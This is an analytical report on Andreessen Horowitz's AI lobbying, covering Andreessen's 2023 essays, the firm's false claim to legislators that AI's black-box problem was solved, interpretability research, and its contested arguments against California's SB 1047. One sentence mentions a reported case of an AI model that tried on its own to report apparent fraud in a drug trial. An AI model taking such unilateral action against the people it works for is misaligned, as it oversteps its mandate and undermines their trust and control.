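# Andreessen Horowitz's AI policy lobbying since Marc Andreessen's 2023 essays

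## What did Andreessen argue in 2023, and how did it become a16z's political program?

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is an American venture capital firm that invests its backers' money in young technology companies and profits when some of them grow large or are sold. Marc Andreessen, who made his name with the Netscape web browser in the 1990s, founded it with Ben Horowitz in 2009. In 2023 Andreessen published two essays arguing that people should build AI fast and that much of the fear of it was irrational or self-serving. Over the following year, he and Horowitz turned parts of that argument into a lobbying program, and the firm began spending on elections.

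The firm had a substantial financial stake in AI. It backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to figures from The Information that TIME repeated. Quartz lists OpenAI among the companies it backs, along with SpaceX and the weapons maker Anduril. Andreessen has also been a director of Meta since June 2008, according to Meta's board page, although a16z often describes Big Tech companies as its opponents. Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* lists him among the 12 board nominees at the May 2026 meeting, and Meta still listed him as a director in July.

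### The two essays

The first of Andreessen's 2023 essays, *Why AI Will Save the World*, came out in June. He argued that smarter people do better on almost everything social scientists measure, from health and income to raising children, that intelligence is why people no longer live in mud huts, and that AI can add to it. He pictured a patient tutor for every child and an assistant for every scientist, and he expected faster growth and new medicines to follow. He also expected fewer deaths in war, because commanders with AI advisers would make fewer uninformed decisions.

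In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Andreessen argued that AI is a "universal problem solver" and that any slowing of it therefore causes deaths, which he called "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names for what he described as a sixty-year campaign against technology.

The murder charge holds only if rushing AI development would not itself kill people on a similar scale. The critic Alan Jacobs objected, in notes on a copy of Andreessen's June essay, that humans have used their intelligence to build weapons as well as vaccines. A tool that multiplies intelligence could multiply both, so Andreessen's argument depends heavily on how well he rebutted concerns about AI's dangers.

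Andreessen considered five fears about AI and rejected four. He treated fears about harmful output as a demand for censorship. He attributed fears about jobs to the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. He argued that machines make goods cheaper, buyers spend what they save on other things, and supplying those things creates new jobs. He also argued that AI would not concentrate wealth, because its owners earn the most by selling to everyone.

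Andreessen called the fear that AI will cause human extinction a "category error". He argued that animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He added that the people who warn of extinction offer no testable hypothesis, and in the text on a16z's site he spent several paragraphs describing them as an apocalyptic cult. His request for a test is fair, and stronger than his first argument, which moves too quickly from "not alive" to "without goals". A chess program is not alive, yet it works toward checkmate while its opponent tries to prevent it, and a more capable system could pursue a harmful end in the same way. Andreessen also did not name any observation that would count against his own forecast.

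Andreessen accepted that the fifth danger, that AI will help bad people do bad things, is real. He argued that hacking, bank theft, terrorism and making bioweapons are already crimes, so the police can enforce existing law, and that governments should use AI for defense. Most of a16z's later AI policy developed from this passage.

Andreessen explained calls for AI regulation with a story economists tell about Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they sincerely believed that alcohol destroyed society, while bootleggers supported it because it removed their legal competitors. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists are the true believers in catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept startups out. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, and that the result is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules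 to protect themselves from competitors. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to rein in the banks that were "too big to fail", but he wrote that the same banks then grew much larger.

The pattern is real enough to take seriously, but Andreessen defines bootleggers as people who profit from new restrictions. That leaves out people who profit from the absence of restrictions, including investors in AI startups. He conceded that attacking people's motives doesn't settle the debate and that their arguments need to be answered on their merits.

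The greatest risk of all, in his view, was that China would win global dominance in AI. He closed with a plan in five parts:

- Big AI companies may build as fast as they can, but may not use "incorrect claims of AI risk" to obtain a protected cartel.
- Startups may do the same, with neither government-protected rivals nor government assistance.
- Open source AI should face "no regulatory barriers" of any kind. The more exact term is open-weight models, AI models whose trained numbers (the weights) anyone can download, run and modify.
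- Governments and companies should work together to use AI against misuse, and against disease, hunger and climate change too.
- The United States and its allies should use private and public power together to make Western AI dominant, even inside China.

### From essay to agenda

Andreessen had Washington in mind from the beginning. He told a podcast host that he wrote the June essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived there, as Shin reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023). On 24 October, eight days after the manifesto, he took his case to the Senate. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues were hosting a series of AI Insight Forums. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, lists Andreessen among the participants, alongside a trade union's technology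 director and the head of an open source research group. His written statement included a "Simple Plan", the phrase he had used to introduce his five points in June. He also asserted in it that developers had solved AI's "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining why a model produces a given output.

In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) announced on 14 December that the firm would support political candidates financially for the first time. "We are non-partisan, one issue voters," he wrote. The firm would back candidates who favored a future built on technology and oppose those who wanted to "choke off" important technologies. On AI, he wanted the law to govern how systems behave "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and legislators measure a model's size by the number of FLOPs used to train it.

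Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) published the fullest statement of the program, *The Little Tech Agenda*, on 5 July 2024. It gave the program its lasting name, "Little Tech" being their term for technology startups. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and promised to support or oppose politicians according to their stance on startup policy, regardless of their party or other positions.

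| | Andreessen, June 2023 | Horowitz, December 2023 | Andreessen and Horowitz, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big companies | Free to build, without regulatory capture | More interested in capture than in progress | Use government to crush startups |
| Startups | Free to compete, without state aid | Need a voice in Washington | Need political defense and friendlier policy |
| Open source AI | No regulatory barriers | Absent | Absent |
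| Misuse of AI | Existing law and defensive AI | AI must obey the law; no rules on research | Absent |
| China | The greatest risk | Not named | A hostile rival, next to an overregulated EU |
| Crypto | Absent from the plan | In favor, with clear rules against bad actors | Complaint about investigations and threats |
| Taxes | Absent from the plan | Absent | Against taxing unrealized gains |

Regulatory capture is the only idea common to all three texts. In June 2023 Andreessen called the big AI companies "jewels of modern capitalism", but a year later the agenda described big incumbents as trying to kill startups before they could grow. The agenda also dropped the argument about extinction, leaving no answer for legislators worried about dangerous AI. That was probably good politics, since fairness to small companies appeals to both parties, unlike a quarrel about apocalyptic cults.

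The position on state aid changed as well. Andreessen had written that startups should not "receive government assistance", but the agenda includes a "whole-of-government program" to help American technology companies succeed abroad, and military procurement that is more open to new firms. The June essay had already supported both positions, since its last point called for government and industry to act together against China. The founders added nuclear power, skilled immigration, and a complaint that regulators pressed banks to drop startups they disliked. AI takes up one line in the list of grievances, after crypto.

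By July 2024, Andreessen Horowitz had put nearly $50 million into political committees, according to Karpf (2024) in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, and most of it went to Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. The firm later backed an AI super PAC, Leading the Future.

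### The endorsement of Trump

On 16 July 2024, eleven days after the agenda, the founders endorsed Donald Trump for president in a podcast episode, Horowitz and Andreessen's *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024). Fortune (2024) set out their three main reasons.

Andreessen objected first to the Biden administration's proposal for a yearly 25 percent tax on the unrealized capital gains of people worth more than $100 million. Unrealized gains are increases in the value of assets that the owner has not sold. A founder's wealth is mostly shares in one private company. Andreessen argued that if investors raised the company's valuation, the founder would owe cash on the gain and have to sell part of the company every year to pay. He called the proposal "the final straw" and predicted that it would end venture capital.

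The second reason was President Biden's executive order on AI, which they thought would give a few large firms control of the most powerful computing, "an OPEC of AI". Andreessen added that White House officials had told them the government could classify whole areas of mathematics, as it had once done with nuclear physics. Colin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, has since said he was in the meeting and that the founders' account is accurate, though he works for them. The third reason was the administration's treatment of crypto, which Andreessen described as a "brutal assault" on a young industry.

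The founders planned to donate their own money, not the firm's, Fortune (2024) reported, and Horowitz later gave his personal support to Kamala Harris, according to Grapevine's *Horowitz's Dual Support Reveals AI Politics in Silicon Valley*. An endorsement based on a candidate's position on taxing large fortunes fits the letter of the one-issue rule, because the agenda by then included such a tax as a technology issue, though voters might not have seen it as one. A Tech Policy Press article had argued in December 2023, when Horowitz's announcement did not mention tax, that the political aim of techno-optimism was to keep venture gains nearly untaxed and venture portfolios nearly unregulated.

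### "Regulate use, do not regulate development"

The July 2024 agenda contained almost no AI policy. McCune and Matt Perault, who had earlier worked at Facebook and became a16z's head of AI policy in November 2024, explained the firm's position in autumn 2025 on the a16z podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. Its core principle, which Perault said the firm had worked out before he arrived, is that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave the building of models alone. Under this principle, people who use AI to cheat consumers, discriminate in breach of civil rights law or commit crimes should face the consequences, but companies should not need a license to train a model. The position also restored protection for open source AI, which was missing from the 2024 agenda.

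Perault complained that nearly everyone he meets hears this as "do not regulate". McCune said he could not think of one case in the portfolio where the firm argued for zero regulation. They have a point, and their tone is very different from Andreessen's remark in 2023 that "we don't even need new laws". But Perault's examples of regulating use were all violations of existing laws, which may explain why listeners think he opposes regulation.

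The principle works well for harms that have a culprit and a victim, such as fraud or a biased hiring tool. It works less well where one misuse could be catastrophic, because punishment then comes too late, or where the developer has published the weights and cannot take them back. It does not address a model that is dangerous without anyone misusing it. Perault and McCune assumed, without arguing for it, the 2023 essay's premise that such models are impossible, so the strength of the principle depends on Andreessen's reasons for that premise.

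It also implies a division of work between Congress and the states. Perault counted state civil rights and criminal law among the proper tools, so states would continue to police what people do with AI. Only Congress would regulate how companies build models. To achieve this, a16z has sought federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

### Whose interests?

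Dave Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University's School of Media and Public Affairs, made the main objection within a week of the agenda's publication. He argued that the agenda was a venture capitalist's wish list. In his view, the firm wants crypto left alone, AI lightly regulated, and government contracts for its portfolio companies because it has invested in all three areas. He also argued that it opposes Big Tech only where Big Tech competes with its portfolio, and is glad to sell startups to the same companies.

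The agenda supports his last point, because in it Andreessen and Horowitz complained that regulators stop big companies from buying startups. Perault unintentionally supplied more evidence when he named Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Google as the giants that a small AI company must compete with. His firm, a16z, backs OpenAI, and Andreessen is a director of Meta.

Two events in 2026 added to the suspicion. Andreessen joined the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board while his firm had billions of dollars at stake in decisions the board helps to shape, according to *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August, it emerged that the Justice Department was investigating whether a16z partners improperly sit on the boards of competing companies. The inquiry centers on two data software firms, Databricks and Fivetran, whose directors include Horowitz and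 his partner Martin Casado, respectively (Stan, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe*). The department had made no final decision and could close the case without acting.

Karpf overstated parts of his case. He wrote that the founders opposed having a Federal Trade Commission that prevents outright fraud, but their agenda contains no such position, and consumer protection law was first on Perault's list of things to enforce. Self-interest also doesn't make an argument wrong, and Perault did not deny that a16z had an interest. He said that its funds run for ten years, so the firm loses money if people come to find AI products unsafe or fraudulent. That gives the firm a reason to want a market people trust, but a weaker reason to worry about harms to people outside the market or harms that arrive after the fund has paid out.

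The firm's better answer is that small companies struggle to bear the cost of compliance. Perault said many of its companies have no general counsel or head of policy, and McCune asked how five people in a garage could follow rules written for a compliance team of a thousand. Karpf did not address this argument, and it is true that a cost that is the same for every company is hardest on the smallest. But the argument applies only to rules that ignore size, and legislators can exempt small developers by setting a threshold. When people assure Perault that a proposal touches only three or five companies, he takes them to be planning for a market in which only three or five companies ever reach the frontier. His objection has some force for a startup that hopes to grow past the threshold, though a company that can pay for training at that scale can presumably pay for lawyers. SB 1047, a 2024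 California bill, had such a threshold and covered only the largest and most expensive models, but a16z still campaigned against it.

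## Was the AI "black box" problem solved, as a16z told legislators?

Researchers had not solved the black box problem when a16z told legislators in 2023 that they had, and they were still working on it in 2025. The firm used the claim to argue that open source AI needs no safety rules. Two of the people who put their names to the claim later admitted it was wrong.

### Four versions of one sentence

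Andreessen made the claim in his written statement to the Senate in October 2023, and a16z or its partners repeated it in three more documents.

| Date | Document | In whose name | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | Statement to a Senate forum | Andreessen | "have now solved this problem" |
| 3 November 2023 | Open letter to President Biden | Andreessen, Horowitz and outside signatories | "have resolved this issue" |
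| 6 December 2023 | Statement to a later Senate forum | Martin Casado, a16z partner | "have now solved this problem" |
| By mid-January 2024 | Written evidence to the House of Lords | a16z | "have resolved this issue" |

The letter to Biden responded to his executive order on AI. McNamara (2023) wrote in *Open Source AI* that he had signed it and that the order's broad definitions threatened open source developers. Better-known signatories included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta. All three are named in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that warns of human extinction from AI.

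A month later, Casado repeated Andreessen's sentence almost word for word in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023). He was addressing senators at a forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios", and the claim was meant to dispel fears of those dangers.

The British evidence is harder to date. The House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, set a deadline of 5 September 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*. Much of the firm's submission is the American text with the country changed, though *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* still says that "America's AI leadership is crucial". The earliest known American version is Andreessen's, from late October, so the firm probably missed the deadline. Critics had found the evidence by mid-January 2024, and the newsletter issue *AI #48* pointed out that a16z had already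 told the White House the same thing.

### Why the argument needed it

Casado used the claim in his statement to support his argument that publishing software makes it safer. He argued that thousands or even millions of people can search every line of published software for flaws, while flaws in a closed product may stay hidden for a long time. This scrutiny, he wrote, "makes overbearing regulations unnecessary". An obvious objection is that inspection doesn't help much if nobody can understand what they are inspecting. Casado's one-sentence answer was that the industry had solved the problem. He cited no research, although he had begun the statement by criticizing people who warn of extinction for offering "minimal or no data".

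His argument works fairly well for ordinary software. If a programmer at a bank writes a rule that refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance, another programmer can read and check it. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant, because they had put each one there for a reason.

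Developers do not write a language model's behavior this way. They write a program that trains the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of models, described this in an interview with 80,000 Hours as growing a model instead of designing it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model will find a very long list of these numbers, with no explanation of what any of them is for.

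So publishing a model gives everyone access to it but does not make it understandable. SCL's *Who's been regulating my AI?*, a British legal commentary, likewise says that publishing an open model's parameters "does not demystify" how it reaches decisions. Outsiders can still usefully test how an open model behaves, but tests cover only the situations that the testers think of.

### What researchers can do: the case of 9.11

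Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output. One of its successes shows that by the end of 2024 the field had made progress but was still far from solving the black box problem.

In 2024 people noticed that chatbots tended to say 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, looked for the cause in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta with about eight billion weights. The lab's researchers studied the model's activations, the temporary numbers it calculates as it processes text. Unlike the weights, these change from one question to the next.

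The team first recorded which words and sentences produced the strongest activation at each position in the model. They then trained another AI to turn those records into a rough English description of each position. When they asked the model which number was bigger, they checked which positions were unusually active, especially at the word "bigger". Some of the descriptions mentioned the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. This made sense of the model's mistake, since September 11 comes after September 9, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. The researchers then suppressed those activations, and the model gave the right answer.

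Suppressing the date and verse activations corrected the mistake, which is evidence that they helped cause it rather than merely accompanying it. But the experiment explains only one wrong answer in one small model. It does not explain how the model compares two decimals correctly once the interference is gone, or how it holds a conversation. The English descriptions are also incomplete, because they indicate what sort of text tends to activate a position but not everything the position does.

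Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book behind If Anyone Builds It, attended the demonstration and applauded as soon as it ended. He had never seen anyone trace a model's mistake to something inside it and remove the cause. He also noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. The demonstration took place more than a year after Andreessen told the Senate that the problem was solved. Anyone could download Llama's weights, but people discovered the 9.11 mistake by asking chatbots questions, and finding its cause took specialists who had to build new tools.

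### Who took it back

According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, Nanda called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus" and "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". He also said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false.

Carmack, who runs a startup that aims to build human-level AI, said he "hadn't proofread" the letter he signed. He called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado also conceded, when pressed, that the claim was untrue. Several months later, he still had it pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline, according to Lovely. Casado and a16z did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

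The mistake was admitted on social media, but If Anyone Builds It reports no known attempt by a16z or any signatory to inform the American or British authorities. The book opposes the firm's position and could have missed a private letter, but no public correction is known. Casado's statement remains on Senator Schumer's website with the sentence intact.

Lovely called the claim a lie, which implies that a16z knew it was false. The evidence for that is suggestive but incomplete. Several signatories of the letter had the expertise to spot the error, including LeCun, one of the world's most accomplished AI researchers. But Carmack's admission shows that at least one expert signed without reading carefully, and the stray reference to America in the British evidence suggests that the firm reused its text in a hurry. Carelessness could explain most of this, but it is a poor excuse, because the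 sentence was a16z's only answer to the main objection to its safety argument and the firm had four chances to check it.

### What the House of Lords concluded

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) published its report on 2 February. The committee thought the British government had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It wanted ministers to do more to promote the technology's opportunities while dealing with near-term risks to security and society. It warned that Britain could otherwise come to depend on foreign technology firms, and it saw a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture.

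Much of this would have pleased a16z, but it is weak evidence that the firm influenced the committee. Written submissions to the inquiry were numbered up to at least 120, and the committee also questioned companies such as Google DeepMind and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Concern about regulatory capture was common at the time. These conclusions also don't require the black box problem to be solved, because a committee could believe that models are opaque and still think ministers were paying too much attention to extinction and too little to fraud.

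### Interpretability since the claim

Interpretability research made real progress after 2023, but it still had major open problems. In July 2024 Chris Olah, who helped found the field and works at Anthropic, wrote that his view of its most important open problems had changed within a year. His note, titled "The Next Five Hurdles", appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) surveyed what remained to be done. More than twenty researchers wrote it, including Nanda and others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and Harvard. If the AI industry had solved the problem in 2023, these researchers would have done it or known about it.

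The heads of three leading AI companies have also acknowledged that researchers do not understand current models well: Sam Altman of OpenAI in 2024, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in 2025. In an essay, Amodei called understanding what models are thinking "a task of overriding importance". He added that their opacity makes it harder to judge whether an AI system could ever be sentient.

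One reason to distrust such statements is that a company may benefit when its product seems mysterious. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* makes this argument about Anthropic's account of a model that tried to report apparent fraud in a drug trial. Readers might think the model made a moral choice and so overestimate its abilities. This warning about publicity is reasonable, but it does little to support a16z's claim, because university researchers with nothing to sell also describe the problem as unsolved.

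Optimists about interpretability also describe a young science. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field and calls outright dismissal of it ill-considered. Yet it also responds to the view that meaningful interpretability is impossible, which would hardly be necessary if the problem had been solved. SignalFire, another venture capital firm, has described the problem as open too. Its article *If we don’t understand AI, how can we build it?* cites a New York Times article about researchers at several companies who were struggling to map even small parts of their models. One team leader at Google DeepMind had lost faith in a popular technique after working on it for a year.

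Nobody has a good measure of how much work is left. *If Anyone Builds It* gives a rough guess that the field is between one fiftieth and one five-thousandth of the way to what the biggest problems require.

### The most charitable reading

None of the four documents named the advances that had supposedly solved the problem. The most likely candidate is a result Anthropic announced in October 2023, the month of Andreessen's Senate statement. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into parts that people can more easily match to single concepts. The method worked on a tiny language model with one layer, but commercial models have dozens.

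Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher and another co-author of the 2025 survey, partly blamed Anthropic in *EIS XIII* (2024). He argued that the company's enthusiastic publicity had led people to think interpretability was solved or soon would be. Readers replied that Anthropic had always said much work remained, and that the error was a16z's own. Casper accepted that these replies were basically fair, but still thought bold headlines had contributed. The headline he quoted came from a May 2024 paper, too late to have misled a16z, though the October 2023 announcement could have. If it did, the firm mistook a promising experiment on a toy model for a solution that worked on real ones.

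Anyone can look up each weight in an open-weight model and follow each multiplication, which is another possible defense of the claim. But this was just as true before any "recent advances", so it can't be what a16z meant. Weights and multiplications are also the wrong level at which to explain the model, much as a list of atoms would be little use for explaining how a car's gears work.

Outsiders can do this kind of research only if they have access to a model's weights. Transluce could trace the 9.11 mistake because Meta had published Llama's. Casado came close to making this point when he warned that academics cannot afford to train large models of their own. It is a good reason to protect open models and a better argument than the one a16z made. But it depends on the black box problem being unsolved, so a16z could not also use it to show that safety rules were unnecessary.

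The claim was also hard to reconcile with a16z's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 would make developers prove that their models could never be used for certain harms. Such a proof would be much harder to produce if developers cannot explain how their own models work. Lovely called a16z's description of the bill untrue.

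## What did a16z say against California's SB 1047, and was it right?

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models check them for catastrophic dangers before release. a16z argued that the bill would burden startups, expose founders to criminal charges and favor closed models over open ones. The firm found several flaws in the wording, and amendments in August fixed most of them. But its central claim, that the bill would soon cover many startups, was wrong.

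### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in February 2024. The bill went through many versions, and a16z's main letter responds to the one of 3 July. That version applied to any "covered model", meaning one whose training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) and required computing that cost more than $100 million at market prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, created another covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 FLOP.

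Before training such a model, the developer had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills large numbers of people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. The developer could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. The bill did not require a license.

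The state's attorney general could sue a developer who broke these rules. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, which came to at least $10 million and $30 million. A court could order the developer to shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

Wiener amended the bill in mid-August, and the California Legislature passed it at the end of the month.

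| | Text of 3 July | Text passed in August |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3×10^25 FLOP, at any cost | Covered from 3×10^25 FLOP if the cost exceeds $10 million |
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Yearly filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, without the perjury clause |
| Civil penalties for developers | For any violation | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
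| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Some changes made the bill stricter. Audits would start two years earlier, and developers would have to publish redacted safety plans. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) had pointed out that the earlier text did not mention models a company uses only in-house. The final text covered in-house use, except for training and testing.

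### How many models would it have covered?

On 1 July, Wiener (2024) wrote to a16z and the startup accelerator Y Combinator to correct what he called inaccurate and inflammatory statements, and said that the bill reached "only large labs, not startups". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless", because even early-stage AI startups routinely spend more than that on training. As evidence, it said that several companies it had invested in had raised well over $100 million. But the threshold applied to the cost of training one model, while a startup's funding also has to cover staff, failed experiments and serving customers.

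The letter then claimed that at least three existing models exceeded the threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP, up from none 16 months earlier. It named Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and OpenAI's GPT-4. The count was wrong because it used the threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The companies had trained these three from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26. Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had reached 10^26, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced ones had used about a tenth of it. The correct count was therefore zero, and there was not yet a covered model to fine-tune.

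The letter's claim that this would change quickly was better supported. It cited an estimate that the computation used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest model took 3×10^25 FLOP in 2024 would train one with 1.23×10^26 a year later, which is above the bill's threshold. But the developers in that position were Google, Meta and OpenAI. The letter also mentioned that more than 40 models had passed 10^23 FLOP by 2023. That is a thousandth of the threshold, and developers at that level would need almost five years of such growth to reach it.

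They would also have to spend over $100 million on a single model. a16z left this out when it cited Moore's Law, the observation that chips improve rapidly at little extra cost, and compared the bill to 1990s export controls that would now cover a smartphone. Those controls set a limit on computing speed. SB 1047 also set a minimum training cost, so cheaper computing would have removed models from its scope. If 10^26 FLOP cost exactly $100 million in 2024 and prices halved every two years, the same training would cost $50 million by 2026 and the bill would not apply. The Assembly committee worried about the opposite problem, that dangerous models might one day be too cheap for the bill to cover.

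An earlier draft gave startups more reason to worry. It also covered any model likely to match the abilities of a 10^26 FLOP model, however little it cost to train, as Mowshowitz explained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. Wiener removed that clause and added the $100 million floor before a16z sent its letter.

### A startup that fine-tunes an open model

A startup might download an open-weight model just large enough for the bill to cover and fine-tune it to review contracts. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI's advice that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens. Computation rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so if the downloaded model had similar training, fine-tuning it would take about 1/65,000,000 of the original computation.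 If the original training cost $100 million, the fine-tuning would cost about $1.50. With ten thousand times as many tokens, the startup would spend about $15,000 and use about 1/2,000 of the computation set as the bill's fine-tuning threshold.

a16z nevertheless told Wiener that the bill would apply to anybody who changed a covered model, however slightly. It pointed out that the bill set no minimum size for a "covered model derivative", which includes modified copies. That is true, but the duties fell on the "developer", and the bill defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. The contract startup would have had no safety plan to write, no auditor to hire and nothing to certify.

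A company would have had to spend about $30 million on fine-tuning, at 2024 prices, to count as a developer. a16z's point about cheaper computing was sound here, because the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. If prices halved every two years, the cost would fall to $7.5 million by 2028, which a well-funded startup could afford. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum, and no agency could change it, as Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

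### Perjury and civil liability

The July text required a senior officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying and to describe the harms its model might cause. Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this categorically false, because perjury means knowingly lying under oath, not making an honest mistake.

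a16z had made the narrower claim that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability", which was accurate. Its letter conceded that perjury requires willfulness, but argued that officers would have to swear to guesses about unlikely events. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, and the filings would become useless. That is a reasonable prediction, but the letter went too far when it suggested that an officer might face charges for leaving out some remote disaster. The August amendments removed the perjury clause.

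On civil liability, a16z was more accurate than Wiener. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The 3 July text did not set that condition for civil penalties, and neither did the wording it replaced. A company could have owed millions of dollars for failing to write an adequate safety plan, even if its model had hurt nobody. The August amendments limited these penalties to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, but the harm did not have to be catastrophic.

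Wiener also argued that victims could already sue any developer under ordinary negligence law. a16z answered that contracts between software companies and their users usually block claims for purely economic loss. But the bill was mainly about deaths and physical destruction, and the victims of a bioweapon would have no contract with the company whose model helped make it.

### Shutdown and open-weight models

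Wiener wrote that the shutdown duty applied only to models in the developer's control. a16z replied that the text did not say this, and the wording was indeed unclear. The July definition listed "a covered model" and, separately, derivatives "controlled by a developer", so the limit seemed to apply only to derivatives. But the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the developer's duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. Wiener and the Assembly committee read it this way. The August text removed the ambiguity by also adding "controlled by a developer" to the first item.

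a16z also claimed that every developer would have to build in a shutdown mechanism, because nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered. This is implausible. The bill used prices at the start of training, and a company about to spend $100 million on computing will have a budget.

The more serious problem for open models was that the bill would have made developers responsible for what other people did with them. The original developer would have had to guard against dangerous derivatives until someone else had fine-tuned the model with 3×10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of the computation used to train the smallest covered model. The Assembly committee, which supported the bill, wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible." A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how customers use the model and cut them off, but Meta cannot do that once people have downloaded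 Llama. A cautious company might have stopped publishing its largest models, and the contract startup could not then have downloaded them.

So a16z was right that the bill favored closed models, though in its letter it argued this mostly by attacking an open-source advisory committee that could issue only guidance. The August amendments reduced the problem but did not remove it. Under the amended bill, developers had to take reasonable care and were responsible only for harms their own model had caused or "materially enabled".

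### The interstate commerce argument

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred that a state may not burden that trade far more than its own residents benefit, a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause. a16z argued that SB 1047 broke this rule because its burdens were "tremendous" and its benefits "essentially nil", since making bioweapons and launching large cyberattacks are already crimes. This argument applies the firm's principle that governments should regulate the use of AI, not its development. But existing criminal laws punish the attacker, whereas SB 1047 would have required precautions from the company whose model made the attack possible, and a judge could easily find some benefit in those precautions.

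The letter cited a 2023 Supreme Court case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, in which most of the justices preserved this balancing test. But California won that case and kept its rules on how farmers in other states must house pigs if they want to sell pork in California.

a16z made a better point about geography. Wiener wrote that the bill applied to any developer "doing business in California", but the definitions in both the July and August texts contained no such limit. A court might have supplied one, because, as the letter itself noted, judges presume that state laws stop at the border. The letter also used that presumption to argue that developers could escape the bill by leaving California. If so, the bill would have put less of a burden on other states, which weakens the commerce argument. The veto meant that no court had to decide.

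### The campaign and its accuracy

In his July letter, Wiener complained about letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website from a16z and Y Combinator, and said neither had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill. a16z replied a month later, urging him to reconsider the perjury clause but offering no replacement text. The journalists Shakeel Hashim and Garrison Lovely reported that the firm also hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and urged voters to oppose the bill.

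Hashim and Lovely accused a16z of building the campaign on "misleading claims and outright lies". Their best example is a16z's statement that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for certain dangerous purposes. The bill required reasonable assurance and specified that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". a16z quoted that definition in its August letter, so at least its lawyers knew by then that the statement was false.

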